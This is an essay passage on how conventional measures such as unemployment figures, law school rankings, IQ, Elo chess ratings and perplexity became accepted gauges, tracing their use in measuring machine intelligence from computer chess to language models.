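# How Institutional Conventions Became Accepted Measures of Machine Intelligence

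## What it means for a measure to be a convention

A convention is an agreed way of counting or comparing that could have been different, and it may or may not also track something real. People describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely in numbers, such as a chess rating, an error rate on photographs, or a chatbot's place in a public ranking, and each of these began as somebody's practical choice. Top-5 error, for years the standard score in image recognition, allows a program five guesses per photograph, because a photograph often shows several objects and the people who labelled it had recorded only one. Newspaper readers who saw the score had little reason to know that.

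Official statistics relied on conventional measures long before computer science did. One example is the number of unemployed people in France, which the evening news announced every month. In *Statistics and Social Critique*, the French statistician and sociologist Alain Desrosières (2014) described two sources for this number. One was a sample survey that used the International Labour Office's definition: an unemployed person has no work, is taking active steps to find some, and could start at once. The other was the register of people enrolled at the national employment office. Statisticians considered the register the poorer source, but it came out every month, while the survey came out once a year and later once a quarter. This gave the register a decisive advantage for monthly news. Viewers took the figure for the state of the labour market, but its form depended a good deal on how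 often an administrative file was published.

The definition also leaves open whether one hour of work a week counts as work, whether enrolling at the employment office is an "active step", and whether a sick person is available. The register had at least eight categories of full and partial unemployment, and someone had to choose which to add up. Desrosières made the general point, which Diaz-Bone and Didier (2016), in *The Sociology of Quantification*, translate as "To quantify is to invent a convention and then to measure." Measuring carefully doesn't settle whether the convention was a good idea.

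Desrosières held that unemployment and inflation are real, even though people can define and count them in many ways and the choice among those ways is more than a technical detail. He knew this from practice, having helped to redraw the occupational categories of the French statistics office in the late 1970s. Didier (2016), in *Alain Desrosières and the Parisian Flock*, recounts that the revision moved artists, clergy and teachers from a residual class called "others" to the managers' group, on the ground that they had a lot of education even if they had little money. This enlarged the managers' group without any of these people changing jobs. But the priests existed under either classification, and a census that missed half of them would be wrong. In *How to be Real and Conventional* (2009), Desrosières described the objects of statistics as existing before anyone measures them and also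 as being, in a way, created by the conventions. Didier reports that working statisticians talk in either way as the situation requires and feel no pressing need to be consistent.

The conventions behind a measure cause the most trouble in comparisons over time. Desrosières (2011), in *The Economics of Convention and Statistics*, argued that before people can count things together they must agree to treat them as equal, and that this equivalence is never given in advance. His example was a dispute from 1991, when two statisticians published figures for the French labour market covering two centuries. "Salary" did not mean the same thing in the early nineteenth century as in the late twentieth, so it was unclear in what sense the figures formed one series. The statisticians' main defence was that they wanted orders of magnitude, which seems fair for a tenfold rise but poor for a ten per cent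 rise. Anyone who draws a single curve of machine ability across several decades faces much the same problem.

The best convention is not necessarily the one people adopt. In 2007 a group of French researchers and activists argued that the search for a "real" unemployment number was hopeless, and proposed a wider count that included people with inadequate work. Desrosières thought the idea was bold, but too bold for the debate at the time. He judged that displacing the familiar figure would have required far more scientific, political and administrative allies than the group had.

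### Numbers that mark and numbers that commensurate

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens distinguish "marking", in which a number stands for a category, from "commensuration", in which numbers stand for amounts, a distinction that Diaz-Bone and Didier take up. Numbers used for marking hardly measure anything. Bus route 40 is not twice route 20, and the city could swap the two numbers without affecting anyone except passengers. *What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019) defines commensuration as comparing different entities according to a common metric. For example, a house price puts the garden, the damp and the distance to the station on one scale, so a buyer can say that one house is worth 20,000 more than another with quite different faults.

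What one may do with a score depends on the kind of scale it uses. The usual classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 sorted scales by the arithmetic they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, as finishing places in a race show who won but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the point at which water freezes. A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiplication also makes sense, and ten kilos of potatoes is twice as much as five.

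People often read a number at a higher level of measurement than it supports. Someone who sees one chatbot ranked first and another fourth may picture a gap, but the ranking gives only their order, and the top four could be nearly equal. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Michael Sauder, a sociologist who has studied university rankings for years, says that if he ran a law school he would try to teach people that a change of one place means nothing while a change of ten might, though he did not sound confident that they would listen.

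### Why outsiders trust numbers

Commensuration discards most of what an expert knows, yet people often prefer the number to the expert. The standard explanation comes from the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), which Berman and Hirschman's *The Sociology of Quantification* calls the one universal reference in the field. An outsider who lacks an expert's training and does not know him personally cannot check his judgement, and may suspect him of favouring his friends. A number produced by a public rule seems to leave less room for favouritism, and in principle someone else could recalculate it. Porter's argument implies that experts turn to figures when they are under suspicion, and that those whose position is secure rely on judgement instead. His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences and made its cost-benefit analyses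 increasingly formal as rival agencies and hostile business interests challenged its projects.

Desrosières borrowed Porter's phrase "tools of weakness" and extended it to politics. Established classes can rely on what everyone takes as natural, while those who want to upset the social order have to use statistics to make injustice visible. He added that it is usually the better-educated among them who do this, because they know how.

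A young research field that needs money from people who cannot follow its arguments fits the description rather well, and it has good reason to offer them a score. But Porter describes trust in the procedure, and an open, repeatable procedure can still measure the wrong thing. That trust also depends on who runs the procedure. In Desrosières's account, a statistic serves as a neutral reference only while people regard the institution behind it as legitimate, and Greece's official statistics lost that standing in the crisis of 2009.

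### Reactivity: what people do once someone measures them

People and organisations tend to change what they do when someone measures them, because they can read the result. This tendency is called reactivity, and the standard study of it is Espeland and Sauder's work on American law schools, published as a paper in 2007 and as a book, *Engines of Anxiety*, in 2016. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks these schools by a formula. The rankings were still fairly new when Espeland and Sauder began their research, so they could interview deans who remembered the time before rankings.

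They proposed two mechanisms, one of which is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If two schools are about equally good and the formula puts one slightly ahead, more of the strongest applicants choose that school. Admissions figures feed into the formula, so the following year the gap is larger and reflects a real difference in the students. Espeland points out in the conversation with Ossandón and colleagues that this reversed the usual order of power, because deans now had to respond to the choices of applicants, who had the least say in how a law school was run.

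The other mechanism is commensuration, which turns differences in kind into differences in amount. The magazine applied one formula to every school, including those whose mission was to train lawyers for public service. A school that did something unusual and valuable got no credit for it unless the formula measured it. The ranking also made each school's position depend on the others. A dean could improve everything about a school and still see it drop because a competitor had improved more or had tried something the dean thought improper.

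Search committees asked candidates for dean what they would do about the rankings. Staff who gathered the careers and admissions data knew colleagues who had lost their jobs because the numbers were too low. Many deans thought the ranking was a bad measure of their school's quality but still managed with it in mind, because applicants and donors used it. Berman and Hirschman observe that the calculation behind all this was almost shockingly simple. The evidence comes largely from interviews, and some schools refused to take part, so it shows how the pressure works better than it shows how large it is. Looking back in 2021, Espeland thought the original account had also understated how numbers can help produce the thing they measure.

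### The case of IQ

Intelligence testing shows the whole sequence over more than a century. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) recalls that the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence test in 1905 to help institutions identify pupils with learning difficulties. The test was meant for a narrow, administrative decision about which struggling children should be taught separately.

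IQ dates from 1912, when the German psychologist William Stern suggested dividing a child's mental age, meaning the age at which an average child does equally well, by the child's actual age. A ten-year-old who performs like an average eight-year-old scores 0.8, or 80 after multiplying by a hundred. This calculation makes no sense for adults, because their performance does not keep rising with age. Testers later replaced it with a score that compares a person with others of the same age, with the average set at 100. They kept the name "quotient", although the score was no longer calculated by dividing ages.

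The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. He used statistics to estimate a single hidden factor behind this pattern, which he called *g*. A modern IQ test may contain up to fifteen tasks, including vocabulary, visual puzzles and repeating strings of digits, and researchers attribute up to nearly half of the variation in IQ scores to *g*. Because cultures disagree about what intelligence is, as do experts within a single culture, some psychologists have proposed studying *g* itself, which would settle the definition statistically.

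Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li do not think it can. Researchers also study narrower abilities, such as working memory, but have not agreed on how many there are or where one ends and the next begins. A long-standing worry is that *g* itself may change with the tasks researchers extract it from. Someone still has to choose those tasks, and the choice reflects what that person thinks intelligence is for.

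For much of the twentieth century, British schools used intelligence tests to send some children into a longer, academic secondary education and others into a shorter one. If a school gives high scorers better teaching, they will probably do better in later tests and later life, and the original score will seem to explain the outcome. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes this form of reactivity as IQ becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. People have also long used the results to justify social hierarchies.

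IQ can be a convention without being a fiction. Scores predict health, length of life, and achievement at school and work, and intelligence researchers regularly cite those correlations in the test's defence. We cannot tell from the argument about conventions alone how much of the prediction comes from something in the person and how much from sorting people by their scores. But hardly anyone who mentions an IQ of 130 is thinking of the test's original purpose, which was to identify French children who needed separate lessons.

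### From IQ tests to benchmarks

In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, a benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A leaderboard publicly ranks systems by their benchmark scores or by comparisons with one another. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that benchmarks resemble IQ tests in structure. Both score performance on standard tasks and often combine the scores into one. The word "intelligence", used for both, describes and praises at once, so people read a high score as both a fact and an achievement.

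They find that value judgements enter in three places, most plainly in the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, a benchmark for English, averages eight language tasks into one score, which its makers offered as a measure of progress toward general-purpose language understanding. The two authors cite critics who found the selection arbitrary and driven largely by convenience. A later benchmark, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, presents its tasks as a contestable list that will change. It reports many metrics side by side, so readers cannot easily say which model did best.

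Researchers usually test a system on examples from the same collection that supplied its training data. A good score is then evidence that the system has learned that collection. Researchers need separate evidence to show that the skill carries over to other data or tasks, and someone has to decide which of those matter.

Their last point is about what economists call path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. Methods that do well on current benchmarks attract researchers, software and suitable hardware, which improve their results further. The two authors say that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, a rival family built on explicit probabilities, would perform after the same investment as neural networks. This is true, but it proves less than the other two points. Neural networks may have attracted the investment because they worked, and the same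 feedback loop would appear whether or not the early leader was the better method.

*Making Intelligence* is a position paper with a mainly ethical aim. It calls for benchmark makers to state and document their values. A measure shaped by values can still be accurate, as IQ's record of prediction suggests. The analogy between intelligence testing and benchmarking is also loose in places. The paper notes that intelligence research asks about heredity and environment, which has no counterpart in benchmarking. A bigger difference, probably, is how far the party being measured can adapt. A school can coach a pupil for a test, but a laboratory can redesign a system from the ground up, retrain it and submit it the next month, so one should expect reactivity to be stronger with machines than it was with children.

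### When a convention has hardened

A convention becomes entrenched when people use it without justifying it, as if it were the natural measure of its subject. Berman and Hirschman observe that the choices behind a number are visible while people are fighting to establish it, and disappear from view once it stabilises and spreads. They suggest that how far its assumptions stay hidden may indicate how successful it is. Desrosières thought that some forgetting was necessary, because a statistic, like a currency, works only if its users stop raising the doubts that surrounded its creation. Sauder says of law school rankings, in the conversation with Ossandón and colleagues, "We don't even imagine what the alternative would be."

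None of these writers offers a checklist, so the five signs below are this report's own working test for measures of machine intelligence. The test concerns only a measure's authority, and a measure could show every sign and still deserve its position. Each sign is a matter of degree, and a measure can show some signs without the others. Law school deans, for example, openly disputed the rankings while running their schools by them.

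1. People report the number without justifying it. A news report gives the unemployment figure and says nothing about registers or surveys. Desrosières remarked that a statistical argument works best "stark-naked", and that too much information about the data kills it.
2. Disputes concern scores and no longer the measure. Competitors argue over who is ahead or whether a result is genuine, and nobody asks why this task and this scoring rule. By this sign the French unemployment figure stayed partly soft, since trade unions kept attacking the method.
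3. Outsiders use it. Investors, lawmakers or applicants make decisions by a number that they had no part in choosing and could not easily reconstruct.
4. People build systems to improve it. In law schools this meant hiring staff who were good at managing the figures. In machine learning it can mean designing the model itself around the score.
5. It outlives its original reason. The problem that prompted the choice goes away, or the measure moves to places where that problem never arose. British schools no longer favour IQ tests for sorting children, but close relatives of those tests remain in use there under other names.

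## Chess ratings as a scale for machine progress

Arpad Elo, a physics professor in Milwaukee and a strong amateur player, developed the Elo chess rating for members of the US Chess Federation, not for computers. The federation already had a rating system devised by its statistician, Kenneth Harkness, who was using it to forecast results long before Elo became involved. Chess for All Ages' *The Harkness Rating System* (2017) quotes a March 1952 magazine column in which Harkness assessed the entrants in a Havana tournament, rating Samuel Reshevsky at 2704 and Miguel Najdorf at 2714. He predicted a very close finish, and the two tied for first place. In a follow-up, he told readers that a gap of less than 50 points was negligible, much as Sauder would like law schools to ignore a one-place change in rank.

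### Two federations with different problems

Harkness's method combined a player's percentage score in an event with the average rating of the opponents. So a player could gain points after losing every game in a tournament, or lose points after winning every game, according to ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* (2003). The gains presumably came when a weak player entered a strong event, where the opponents' average rating was so high that even a score of zero raised his own rating.

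In 1959 the federation's president, Jerry Spann, named a committee to revise the rating system, with Elo as chair. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) recalled finding that rating players was basically a measurement problem, and that no rating system in use had drawn on measurement theory, which was by then well over a century old. The existing systems had won acceptance because their rankings generally agreed with what knowledgeable players already thought. The federation adopted Elo's replacement at its 1960 meeting in Saint Louis, according to the World Chess Hall of Fame's *Arpad Elo*.

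In 1950 the World Chess Federation, known by its French initials FIDE, named 27 players as the first official grandmasters, on grounds that Elo described as subjective and to some extent political. It later introduced numerical criteria. For a result to count towards the grandmaster title, a player had to score 55% against the grandmasters in the tournament, 75% against the international masters and 85% against everyone else. In an event with five grandmasters, seven international masters and three untitled players, that came to 11 points out of 15. The rule treated all players with the same title as equally strong. FIDE eventually wanted finer distinctions, so in 1970 it adopted Elo's rating system, which let it set the required score by the average rating of the field. This history fits Porter's account of why institutions turn to numbers.

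The players responded as the deans in Espeland and Sauder's study later did. Winter's *Chess Ratings* reprints a column by the English master William Hartston, who met Elo at the 1974 chess olympiad in Nice. Players there pressed Elo to bend the rules so that they could have titles. Elo told Hartston, "I think I have created a monster," after the last of them had gone.

### What Elo inherited

Elo knew S. S. Stevens's classification of scales and chose an interval scale. He assumed that a player's performances vary from game to game around an average, in a bell-shaped normal curve. The weaker player wins when he plays well enough and his opponent plays badly enough. Elo chose one standard deviation of these performances as his unit, and about two-thirds of them fall within that distance of the average.

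Elo's rating unit had a statistical meaning, but he took the numbers from existing chess convention. He set one standard deviation at 200 points because Harkness's federation already divided its players into classes 200 points wide. He also kept 2000 as the mark of a strong club player and left ratings at four digits, although he remarked that four-digit accuracy "was not present". He wrote that these features were already traditional when he arrived, that players accepted them, and that the numbers for any level of play were "entirely arbitrary". The scale only had to start high enough that no novice's rating fell below zero.

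The international scale is an extension of the American one. *Chess Life* published Elo's first international list in August 1962, and *Great Chess Quotes* (2019), a forum thread, transcribes his explanation. He began with three tournaments held between 1880 and 1882, took fifteen leading players who had appeared in at least two of them, and set their average at zero. He then worked forward through about eighty years of tournaments, rating each new player against those already rated. Finally, he aligned the results with the American scale, using masters from the United States who had played both at home and abroad. This put Mikhail Botvinnik at 2736 and Bobby Fischer at 2713. If Elo had kept his original zero, the world's best players would probably have had ratings in the low hundreds.

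FIDE's official list required a second link between rating scales. Elo's committee compiled the results of the 208 most active international players from 1966 to 1968, gave the group an arbitrary average, and had a computer recalculate every rating until the numbers changed little, which took eight rounds. About a dozen of the players already had American ratings, and these set the level for all the others. Fischer headed the first official list in 1971 with a rating of 2760, according to ChessBase's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo, creator of the game's rating system* (2025). His 70-point lead over Boris Spassky came from their results, but the 2760 itself depended on the rating American officials had chosen for a good club player.

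### From a gap in points to a prediction

The formula in general use today gives player A's expected score against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Ra and Rb are the two ratings. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and E is 0.5. A 400-point lead makes the odds ten to one anywhere on the scale.

The divisor of 400 in the rating formula is a convenience. University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes, suggests that it arose from wanting a lead of one class, 200 points, to mean an expected score of 75%, or odds of three to one. Three is ten raised to the power 0.477, so a 200-point lead should correspond to an exponent of 0.477. Rounding that exponent to a half gives a divisor of 400. The odds then become the square root of ten, about 3.16 to one, and the expected score becomes 76%.

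Elo's book has a table based on the normal curve instead. Regan says in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the US federation began with that curve and later switched to the present formula. The choice of curve makes no practical difference for most games.

| Lead in rating points | Expected score, Elo's 1978 table | Expected score, present formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
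| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 600 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

After a game or a tournament, the player's rating changes by this rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

Suppose a player rated 1600 beats one rated 1800. The exponent is 200/400, so the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. He scores 1, which is 0.76 more than expected, so with K at 32 he gains about 24 points. He would have gained about 8 points for a draw and lost about 8 for a defeat.

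Rating organizations have to choose K, which sets how much weight recent results get. Elo reported that the US federation used 32, because most of its events were short weekend tournaments and its players' strength varied widely. FIDE used 10 for its steadier professionals, so the same win adds less than 8 points.

The rule also fixes the fault in Harkness's system. The expected score is always above zero, so a player who loses every game must drop in rating. The fault nearly came back through a shortcut that the federation used with desk calculators, under which the loser gave up 16 points and got back 4% of the gap in ratings. Anyone who lost to an opponent more than 400 points stronger would have gained points. The federation prevented this by counting every gap above 350 as 350, which introduced a small bias.

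### Why a rating holds only within its pool

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so if a federation added 500 points to everybody's rating, every prediction would stay the same. If two groups of players never meet, each can have a member rated 2400, but the ratings can't be used to predict which of them would win. Some players have to compete in both groups before the two sets of ratings can be compared.

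The meaning of a rating also drifts over time within one pool of players. A junior typically enters with a low rating, improves, takes points from older players, and retires years later with more points than he brought. Those points leave with him, so everyone else's ratings fall even though nobody is playing worse. Elo called this deflation and proposed several ways of adding points back. The mathematician John Beasley, whom Winter quotes, considered Elo's control of deflation "a delusion". Mark Glickman, a statistician who has designed rating systems, reports in *US Chess Ratings* that the ratings of American players aged 35 to 45 generally fell during the 1990s, although ratings in that age group should be fairly stable. FIDE has recently had the opposite problem, and in 2024 it revised its rules to deal with inflation linked to an influx of children and beginners.

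Elo ratings are even weaker for comparing players from different eras. In a letter printed by Winter, the chess historian Ken Whyld asked readers to imagine Elo ratings for athletes. An Olympic champion might be rated 2600 whether he won last week or fifty years ago, though the older winner's time might not qualify today. Chess has no equivalent of a stopwatch, and its ratings measure how players did against the people they played.

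The rating still predicts results between players in the same pool reasonably well, and statisticians keep revising it to fix its flaws. Harvard Gazette (2026) describes a new model by Glickman that estimates the chance of a draw directly, because treating a draw as half a win and half a loss can leave the ratings of elite players stagnant. The Elo name has also spread to football, online games such as World of Warcraft, and public rankings of chatbots.

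### How computer chess acquired a ready-made scale

In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He liked the game because its rules and goal were sharply defined, and because it was neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) points out that draughts and Go had much the same virtues. He argues that programmers chose chess because of what people had built around it over the previous century. They could use its notation, libraries of recorded games and tournaments, and rely on the public's belief that a good chess player must be clever. Choosing chess also gave them its rating system.

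In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was using for chess, and he called the game the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed in bulk because it is cheap and multiplies fast. Two years later MacHack Six, written by Richard Greenblatt and others at MIT, became the first program to beat a person in official tournament play. It also beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI who had mocked the chess programs of the day but never claimed to be a skilled player. Researchers used his defeat to deflect his criticism, though it had no bearing on his argument. From 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion.

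Ensmenger thinks the rating mattered mainly because it made progress visible. Researchers working on language and automated reasoning had nothing comparable. In the 1970s, when a hostile report to the British research council led to cuts in AI funding, the chess programmers could point to a rating that rose every year.

Chess programs' ratings rose largely because of one method, called minimax. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those, down to some fixed depth. It scores each final position, mostly by counting material, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen 9. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will always pick its best move. A faster computer can look further ahead with the same program, so each new generation of hardware brought stronger play without new ideas about chess. Shannon had preferred a selective program that examined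 only promising moves, as people do. After Chess 4.0, a minimax program, won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned selective programs.

Two details of the rating systems probably mattered, although Ensmenger calls the details irrelevant because all that mattered was that the systems gave clear numbers. Elo's scale has equal steps, which encouraged people to draw a straight line through the results. It also has human labels, so people could read any point on the line as "club player" or "master". The programmers had no reason to ask why a master stood at 2200, because the convention was already established when they adopted it.

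In the late 1970s Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec devised an alternative to ratings, a test of 24 chess positions that both people and programs could take. Twelve positions were tactical and twelve involved longer-term strategy. Scores ranged from two correct answers to 21, and people with higher ratings scored higher. Regan reports that Belle, one of the best machines of its day, performed at a rating of about 2150 on the test. Unlike a rating, such a test can show which kinds of positions a program handles badly. But victories over people remained the main measure of progress.

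### Rating points per move of lookahead

Hardware improved on a fairly regular schedule, which raised the question of how many rating points a given increase in speed would add. Ken Thompson, who built Belle, had the machine play against a copy of itself that looked one ply further ahead, a ply being one move by one side. In matches of twenty games, the three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, and the four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply version. Elo's formula converts these scores into rating gaps of roughly 240 and 170 points. Over several depths, Thompson found a steady gain of about 200 rating points per ply, but a later experiment with Joe Condon showed smaller gains beyond seven plies.

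The computer scientist Monty Newborn had suggested a simpler rule, that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. The two findings are roughly compatible. Programs of that period needed about five and a half times as much computation to search one ply deeper. That is nearly two and a half doublings, so Newborn's rule implies about 250 points per ply. Ensmenger writes that the performance of minimax "scaled linearly" with hardware, but if performance means rating, this overstates the gain from faster hardware, because under Newborn's rule a program needs a machine about a thousand times faster to gain 1,000 points.

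Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion who built the HiTech machine at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that no single curve related rating to speed by comparing HiTech with LoTech, the same program with most of its chess knowledge removed. In a mid-1990s online discussion started by Uski, the programmer Robert Hyatt recalled that the two programs produced drastically different curves, and that both differed from Thompson's. He said that any change to a program could "blow the curve away". Andreas Junghanns, a researcher in Alberta, replied that Berliner's comparison rested on only 16 games and that one crucial data point was an estimate. He thought all the published self-play data was extremely noisy. His own group could establish diminishing returns in chess only by using measures other than ratings and win percentages.

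Thompson's twenty-game matches have the same weakness. A score of 4 out of 20 is compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 150 to about 350 points, even at a fairly low confidence level. Belle was also playing against versions of itself, and a version that reliably beats a shallower copy may not do equally well against people, who make different kinds of mistakes.

A calculation that John Stanback posted in the same discussion shows the stakes of the argument. He supposed that a program examining 1,000 positions a second was rated 2200, that the first doubling of speed would add 70 points, and that each further doubling would add 10% less than the one before. The program would then reach 2763 at 64 million positions a second, and no increase in speed would take it past 2900. If every doubling were instead worth the full 70 points, its rating at 64 million positions a second would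 be about 3300. The data available in 1996 were not good enough to rule out either answer.

### The forecasts

The earliest forecasts did not use ratings. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1968 John McCarthy, another founder, bet the Scottish champion David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. (Regan names Allen Newell, not McCarthy, as the other party to the bet.) Levy won the bet but lost to the machine Deep Thought in 1989, eleven years after the deadline.

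By 1990 specialists had search data, but they still drew opposite conclusions. Berliner and his co-workers inferred from extensive self-play that deeper search, without more chess knowledge, would not "in any foreseeable time" produce a machine of world championship level. Feng-hsiung Hsu and the Deep Thought team projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with some lines followed much further, would reach a rating of 3400. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. Regan judges that IBM's Deep Blue, the machine that came out of the Deep Thought work, landed between the two projections. Nobody ever tested the Berliner group's prediction about search without more knowledge, because Deep Blue's designers put a good deal of chess knowledge into its hardware. Thompson's estimate was rather more accurate. In what he later called a back-of-the-envelope calculation, he put world-class play at 12 or 13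 plies, about the depth of Deep Blue's basic search.

L. Stephen Coles made the best-known successful forecast from chess ratings. In *Computer Chess*, a Dr. Dobb's article written around 1993, he fitted one straight line to the ratings of the best programs, which had risen by 40 points a year, and another to the best human ratings, which had risen by two points a year. The lines crossed in 1997, at a rating of about 2,820 "plus or minus some 10 points". Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997.

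The prediction's accuracy is less impressive on inspection. Coles gave the strongest machine at the time a rating of 2,550 or a little more, and lines drawn from that starting point with his own slopes do not meet until about 2000. He also didn't trust his line. After hearing that IBM's next machine might be rated 3,400, he suggested that the real date could be 1994. He was also predicting when the ratings would cross, whereas the 1997 event was a match result.

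In *Robot* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec plotted the progress of chess machines in retrospect, from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. His method of comparing computers with brains by processing power implied that the machines had reached the champion's level with about 3% of a human brain's capacity. He found it plausible that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with 3% efficiency, and took this as support for his general forecast that machines would match people at more common skills in the coming decades. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency separately, and it is hard to see which percentage would have counted against the theory. The early part of the curve is also doubtful, because AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources for the ratings (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020).

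The rating lines predicted better than Simon's intuition did, and anyone who used them in 1985 to argue that a machine champion was one or two decades away would have been right. But they were not precise enough to predict the year, and they could not support any conclusion about skills other than chess.

### Deep Blue and the missing rating

Deep Blue won its second match against Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Elo's formula converts that score into a lead of about 58 rating points. But Elo calculated that a performance rating over six games has a standard deviation of about 115 points, so the result is compatible with Kasparov having been the stronger player. Elo wanted at least thirty games before he would trust a rating, and the US federation treats ratings based on 25 games or fewer as provisional. Ensmenger remarks that Deep Blue played too few games to receive a rating. It played Kasparov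 twelve times, including the 1996 match, which Kasparov won 4–2, and IBM dismantled the machine after the second match. Its predecessor Deep Thought had a better claim to a rating, having won an intermediate Fredkin award for achieving a grandmaster's rating over 24 consecutive games.

Regan later tried to estimate the missing rating from the moves played. He had a stronger program, Rybka 3, analyse the games, then used a statistical model trained on thousands of human games to convert the quality of each side's moves into a rating. For the 1997 match, this method gives Deep Blue a rating of 2850, give or take 190, and Kasparov 2585, give or take 260. The two ranges overlap, and Regan warns that his method measures how closely a player resembles Rybka. Still, the result suggests that Kasparov, the first player to pass 2800, was well below his usual form.

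AI Impacts says machine ratings passed the best human rating in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, above Kasparov's peak of 2851. By 2020 the top rating on that list was 3558. But the Swedish list ranks computers, and as Regan says, games between computers do not connect to the human rating system. The 2902 and the 2851 come from different pools, so the comparison is only as reliable as the method used to link them, and the exact year in which one passed the other is close to meaningless. Nobody now doubts that machines are far stronger than people at chess, because they win whenever the two play.

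### Racing fruit flies

McCarthy had compared chess to the geneticists' fruit fly. After Deep Blue's victory, he complained in *Science* that his colleagues had used chess as geneticists would have used fruit flies if they had started breeding them to race in 1910. There would have been some science, he wrote, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

Ensmenger's history describes how tournaments and ratings steered computer chess away from the study of human thought. In 1958 Newell and Simon wanted a program that made good moves for the right reasons, because they hoped to learn how people think. Tournaments and ratings rewarded good moves regardless of the reasons. Minimax was the easiest way to raise a program's rating, so it displaced the selective programs that might have taught researchers something about thought. Psychologists, meanwhile, were finding that strong human players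 seldom look more than a move or two ahead and rely mainly on recognising patterns. By the time a machine beat the champion, Ensmenger says, it was playing practically a different game. He writes that computers got much better at chess, "but increasingly no one much cared."

This is a clear case of reactivity. Ensmenger shows convincingly that researchers abandoned selective programs in the 1970s, but it is harder to establish what they lost, because he does not show that these programs would have succeeded on the computers of the time if researchers had persisted. Areas of AI without a rating to pursue were not producing great insights into the mind either, which was why chess stood out.

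Later events also count against the stronger forms of the thesis. When Ensmenger wrote in 2011, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs, and some researchers hoped that Go would make a better fruit fly than chess because minimax was of so little use there. They were right, since Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016 by combining search with neural networks that had learned which moves were worth considering. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. In chess this was a return to the selective search that Shannon had preferred, with the selection learned instead of written by hand. DeepMind reported AlphaZero's progress in Elo points, and AI Impacts read its chart as showing a rating just under 3500 in chess. Elo ratings had favored minimax for forty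 years, but they also worked well as a measure of research that carried over from one game to another.

So the rating was probably not mainly to blame. A program's rating rose however it won its games, and for several decades the easiest way to win more was to buy faster hardware. McCarthy's complaint holds up best on the point he and Simon cared about most, since neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero was an attempt to model human thinking. Chess did eventually teach researchers a little about people, but by a different route. Regan compared a program's evaluations of positions with the results that human players went on to achieve from them. He found an S-shaped curve at every level, about 60% steeper for players rated in the 2600s than for those in the 1600s. He interprets the steeper curve as a sign that stronger players perceive an advantage more sharply.

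Coles predicted that a victory over the champion would do little for the rest of AI. He thought that brute force would not carry over to robotics or expert systems, and he expected to miss the chess rating, "a ready-made quantitative linear scale" that let researchers see how far they still had to go. He wrote in Dr. Dobb's that speech, language and common sense had no scale as clear, and that researchers would have to define one as part of the problem.

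## Perplexity, from the difficulty of a speech task to the quality of a model

Speech researchers had been using a scale as clear as the chess rating for about fifteen years when Coles wrote that speech and language had none. The scale, called perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely words a program has to choose from at each point in a sentence. IBM engineers introduced it in 1977 to measure how hard a speech recognition task was. Researchers now use almost the same calculation to measure how good a language model is. A language model is a program that gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text.

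### Why vocabulary size was a poor guide

IBM set up its speech recognition group in 1972. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist at Cornell, joined for a summer job and was soon running it. IBM had commercial reasons for starting the group. Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that the company feared computers would soon be powerful enough for every purpose, and that someone pointed out how much computing speech recognition would need. The US defence research agency ARPA had started its own speech project in 1971, with Carnegie Mellon University and several other laboratories. IBM staff attended the project's meetings but did not compete.

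Both sides tested their programs on small artificial languages, in which a grammar determined which words could follow each other. IBM's "New Raleigh" grammar produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Because the languages differed in difficulty, a program that recognised 95% of the words in one was not necessarily better than a program that recognised 90% in another. Researchers needed a way to tell how hard each language was.

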